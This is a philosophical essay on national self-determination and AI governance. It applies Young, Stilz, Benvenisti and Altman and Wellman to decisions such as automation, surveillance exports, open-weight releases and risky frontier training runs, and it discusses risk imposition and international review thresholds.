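Leaving a country alone may not be enough to let it govern itself. Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, argues that a stronger people can dominate a weaker one without interfering in its decisions, by setting the conditions under which it must act. She says the United States arguably dominates Mexico in this way. It seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's internal affairs, but American government policy and organizations restrict what Mexicans can do.

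AI can create similar dependence. Suppose a country's hospitals, tax office and schools all run on one American model. The US government never tells the country's leaders what to do, but they know that a trade dispute could end their access to the model. They may drop a tax on technology companies before anyone threatens to cut them off. If self-determination means only freedom from interference, this doesn't violate it.

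Young would keep a presumption against interference but add a right to negotiate. Outsiders who believe another people's actions harm them could bring their claim to a body in which both are members with equal status. Poorer members would get enough support to negotiate effectively. Countries could also deal directly with one another on matters that concern only them, so the proposal doesn't require a world government.

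Stilz also worries about domination, but she usually proposes separate institutions for a people under alien rule. Applied to AI, her approach suggests helping the dependent country run its own models, while Young's suggests joint rules on when a supplier may cut off its access. Most countries cannot afford a frontier model, so joint rules may be the only realistic protection for many of them.

Young developed her account with indigenous peoples, Israelis and Palestinians in mind. These groups live among other peoples and share land and water with them. It is less clear how much her account requires of countries that are far apart. Every large economy restricts the options of smaller ones to some degree, and if there were a right to negotiate over every such restriction, the negotiations would never end. The right makes most sense where one country depends heavily on another and has no good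 alternative.

### The accounts applied to four AI decisions

The table below applies the principles from these works to four decisions that none of them discusses. Under the all-affected principle, foreigners would get a vote on all four.

| Decision | Stilz | Young | Benvenisti | Altman and Wellman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating work that a foreign contractor used to do | Decide alone | Negotiate if the contractor's country has few alternatives | Consider the workers | Decide alone |
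| Selling surveillance tools to a repressive police force | Outside regulation | Joint rules | Hear the people the police will watch | No right to make the sale |
| Releasing open weights | Depends on what the model can do | Negotiate, including about access | Consider both victims and users | Depends on the threat |
| A frontier training run with a small chance of global catastrophe | Outside regulation | Joint decision | Hear foreigners and accept some cost | Unclear |

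Automation comes closest to Nozick's example. The contractor's staff wanted the client to choose them, but the client chose someone else. Altman and Wellman use Articles 3 to 20 and 25 to 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a rough list of what people need for a decent life. It omits Article 23, on the right to work, but includes Article 25, on an adequate standard of living. Losing a contract therefore doesn't violate the rights that matter for legitimacy, though sudden destitution could threaten them. The workers' own government has the main duty to prevent that destitution. Benvenisti would ask the client's government for help that burdens it little, such as a rule requiring early notice. Young would ask for more where a country depends on outsourcing as heavily as the Philippines does.

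The accounts largely agree that a country can't invoke self-determination to defend the sale of surveillance tools to police who will use them to find and detain critics, because such a sale threatens essential rights. The buyer's agreement doesn't change this. On Altman and Wellman's theory, a government that fails to protect its people's basic rights has no right of self-determination, so it can't accept the risk on their behalf. The accounts differ mainly about procedure. Benvenisti's approach would let Ugandan rights groups give evidence to the European or Chinese official deciding whether to approve an export, while the all-affected principle would give Ugandans a vote on it.

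A country may decide for itself whether to allow an open-weight release that adds little to what criminals can already do, much as it may with a textbook. If tests show that a model can reliably shut down hospitals, releasing it threatens patients' lives, and the decision is no longer the country's alone. Young's account also applies if the developer keeps the weights, because people abroad then depend on a service that a foreign company can withdraw. This dependence is a reason to negotiate over access to the closed model, but it doesn't oblige a country to release dangerous weights.

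The accounts differ most on the training run. A global catastrophe would violate almost everyone's rights, but it probably won't happen. Stilz's limit covers decisions that threaten essential rights, which plausibly include decisions that put people's lives at serious risk. But Altman and Wellman speak of threats that are both substantial and recurrent, and a single run may not count as recurrent.

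Self-determination is also a strange defence for risking a catastrophe that would reach other countries. Benvenisti, in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, asks how a sovereign that answers to no other authority can have a duty to respect the independence of other sovereigns. One answer is that a country claiming self-determination as a right of all peoples has to grant it to the others. A catastrophe could end their self-government along with their lives, so self-determination is also a reason against the training run.

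### Whether a risk that never comes true wrongs anyone

Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 1 per cent of the world's people. If no disaster happens, the developer might say that nobody has anything to complain about.

Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Stephen Perry has argued that it isn't, since a person who escapes injury is no worse off. Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that it is, because people have an interest in avoiding the exposure. John Oberdiek holds that imposing a risk restricts people's freedom by taking away safe options. But an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs him, even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out.

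Not every risk wrongs the people exposed to it, since driving to work puts pedestrians at risk. Nozick tried to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. He thought people could stop someone with epilepsy from driving but had to compensate him, because driving is a normal and important part of life. They could stop someone from playing Russian roulette on others, or from using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, without compensating him. A frontier training run looks more like the manufacturing process, since very few organizations do one, though its developer could argue that building new technology is a normal activity for a nation. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution radically mistaken. Compensation also can't help people who die in a catastrophe.

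A risk that is small for each person can also be large in total. In the example, a person's chance of dying is 1 in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/100). Road traffic kills about 1.19 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, or roughly 1 in 6,700, so the run is about a fifteenth as dangerous to the average person as a year of traffic. But among 8.2 billion people, it would cause 82,000 deaths on average. Someone who considers only the danger to each individual may approve a risk that no government would accept if it counted all the deaths.

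Repeated runs add up to a much larger risk. If ten developers each carried out two such runs a year for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The average person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 500 (200 × 1/100,000), compared with about 1 in 670 from ten years of traffic. This answers the doubt about whether the threat is recurrent. A country that claims the right to decide alone to take a 1 in 1,000 chance has to allow other countries the same right, so it should consider what happens if they use it.

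Defenders of the all-affected principle also have to decide how to treat risk. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. If only actual effects count, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the decision has been made and its effects have occurred. Robert Goodin therefore includes everyone whom the decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding who belongs in which electorate, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone.

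Governments have to set rules about catastrophic risks before they know who will be harmed. Before a training run, even the people who will turn out to be unharmed have reason to object to it, and their objection is strongest when the developer could make the run safer at modest cost.

### Whether benefits abroad can offset risks abroad

The foreigners who benefit from a country's AI may not be the ones who bear its risks. Developers often point to the benefits, which are relevant, and Benvenisti's duty covers people whom a policy helps as well as those it harms. Suppose an open-weight model saves clinics in country C $500 million a year, while criminals use it to cause $50 million of damage to hospitals in country D. The world gains $450 million, but D loses $50 million. If C or the developer's country paid for D's losses, D would have little financial complaint. Otherwise, the developer's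 country is making D bear a loss for C's gain.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test in countries where most people use the roads. AI could come closer to meeting it if developers gave poorer countries cheap access to their models and shared medical discoveries. AI clearly fails the test for a farmer who faces the same chance of a catastrophe as everyone else but will never afford to use it.

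Even people who stand to gain may disagree about whether the gain is worth the risk. A man with a fatal illness might accept a much larger chance of disaster for a possible cure than his healthy daughter would, and neither has authorized a foreign company to decide for them.

The accounts differ over how much harm benefits can excuse. Benvenisti asks governments to weigh interests, so a large benefit could justify a modest harm. Altman and Wellman treat basic rights as limits on what a state may do, so profits or cheaper software can't justify violating them. It is less clear how they would judge an AI system that might save some people's lives and end others'. Benefits also matter when outsiders want to stop a project. A regulator that blocks a safe medical model harms the patients the model would have helped, and should weigh that harm too.

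### Who decides what counts as significant harm

"Significant" and "substantial" are vague, and the interested parties will interpret them to suit themselves. The developer's country has money and prestige at stake, so it will tend to call a danger small, while its rivals will tend to call it large. A receiving country might also call competition from a cheaper product a significant harm to protect its own companies.

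Letting everyone at risk vote on the threshold is circular, because the threshold must already be set to determine who is affected enough to vote. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan's argument that democracy can't settle who belongs to the group that decides, since the group has to exist first. Arash Abizadeh would start with a global public, from which smaller democracies derive their right to govern themselves. Stilz replies that even a global majority would lack the authority to override basic rights, for example by forcing the Navajo Nation to merge with a larger state. That limit rules out clear violations, but it doesn't determine whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is too high.

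The rival all-subjected principle would give votes only to people subject to the laws in question. Few Kenyans are subject to American AI law, so it would exclude nearly all of them, even if an American training run might kill them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties in the best version of this principle too, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

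International law requires states to try to prevent significant harm to other countries from activities on their territory, and the UN's International Law Commission applied this duty in 2001 even to a small chance of disastrous physical harm. Someone still has to decide what chance is low enough to accept. Experts' estimates for AI differ so much that, under a rule such as "no more than 1 in 100,000", people would argue about the estimate instead of the limit.

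A threshold based on tests would be easier to apply. Countries could agree, for instance, that outside review begins when a model can copy itself to other computers or break into well-defended networks without help. An independent panel with members from countries with and without frontier developers could update the list of abilities that trigger review. The developer should have to supply the evidence, because it runs the tests and holds the records.

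The developer's country would have good reason to hesitate, since a rival's expert on the panel might use reviews to cause delays or learn commercial secrets. The panel could reduce these risks by working from test results without seeing the model's weights, and by ruling within a fixed period. A country that rejected even those terms would be asking everyone else to trust its own estimate of how dangerous the model is.

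### What outsiders may claim above the threshold

Governments owe foreigners consideration even when a policy's effects on them fall well below any threshold of significant harm, since it usually takes little effort to ask what those effects will be. Above that threshold, consideration is not enough, because a government can take foreigners' interests seriously, decide that its own citizens' gains are larger, and go ahead with a project that puts millions of people in danger.

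Stilz proposes international courts or oversight bodies for decisions that significantly harm outsiders or threaten their essential rights, perhaps with proportionate representation for non-Western countries. She also thinks countries can be required to join global institutions where basic justice depends on their cooperation, as with climate change and refugees. A risk of global catastrophe from AI fits her reasoning, because a country with no frontier developer can't protect its people alone.

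Altman and Wellman would resist a body that could overrule legitimate states. Part of the disagreement disappears if countries keep the power to license training runs but agree on minimum standards and let outsiders check compliance. A country can be bound to respect foreigners' rights without giving anyone else authority over its laws. The two sides still disagree about what should happen when a generally decent state and an outside regulator assess a dangerous run differently. Stilz has the better answer, because people who would die in a disaster gain nothing from the good record of the country that caused it.

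A worldwide vote would be a poor way to judge a particular training run. Most voters couldn't assess the evidence, and a large country could help its industry by outvoting smaller ones. Still, the argument from equality is strongest here, because everyone may lose their life and nobody can move somewhere safe. Representation on a regulatory body would partly answer that argument, but it would work less well for people whose governments don't represent them, so the body should also hear from independent scientists and citizens' groups.

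A foreign state's right to regulate an AI project doesn't imply a right to use force against it. Benvenisti acknowledges that sovereigns have often invoked "humanity" to disguise colonial and other illegitimate interventions. He presents trusteeship as a way to limit powerful states and give foreigners a voice, not as a licence to intervene. A military strike on a data centre could be far more dangerous than the project it was meant to stop. If the training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 82 million people, and the strike had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war that killed as many, the strike would be ten times as dangerous. Trade conditions, such as refusing to buy services built on an unreviewed model, are much less risky and give the developer's country time to reconsider.
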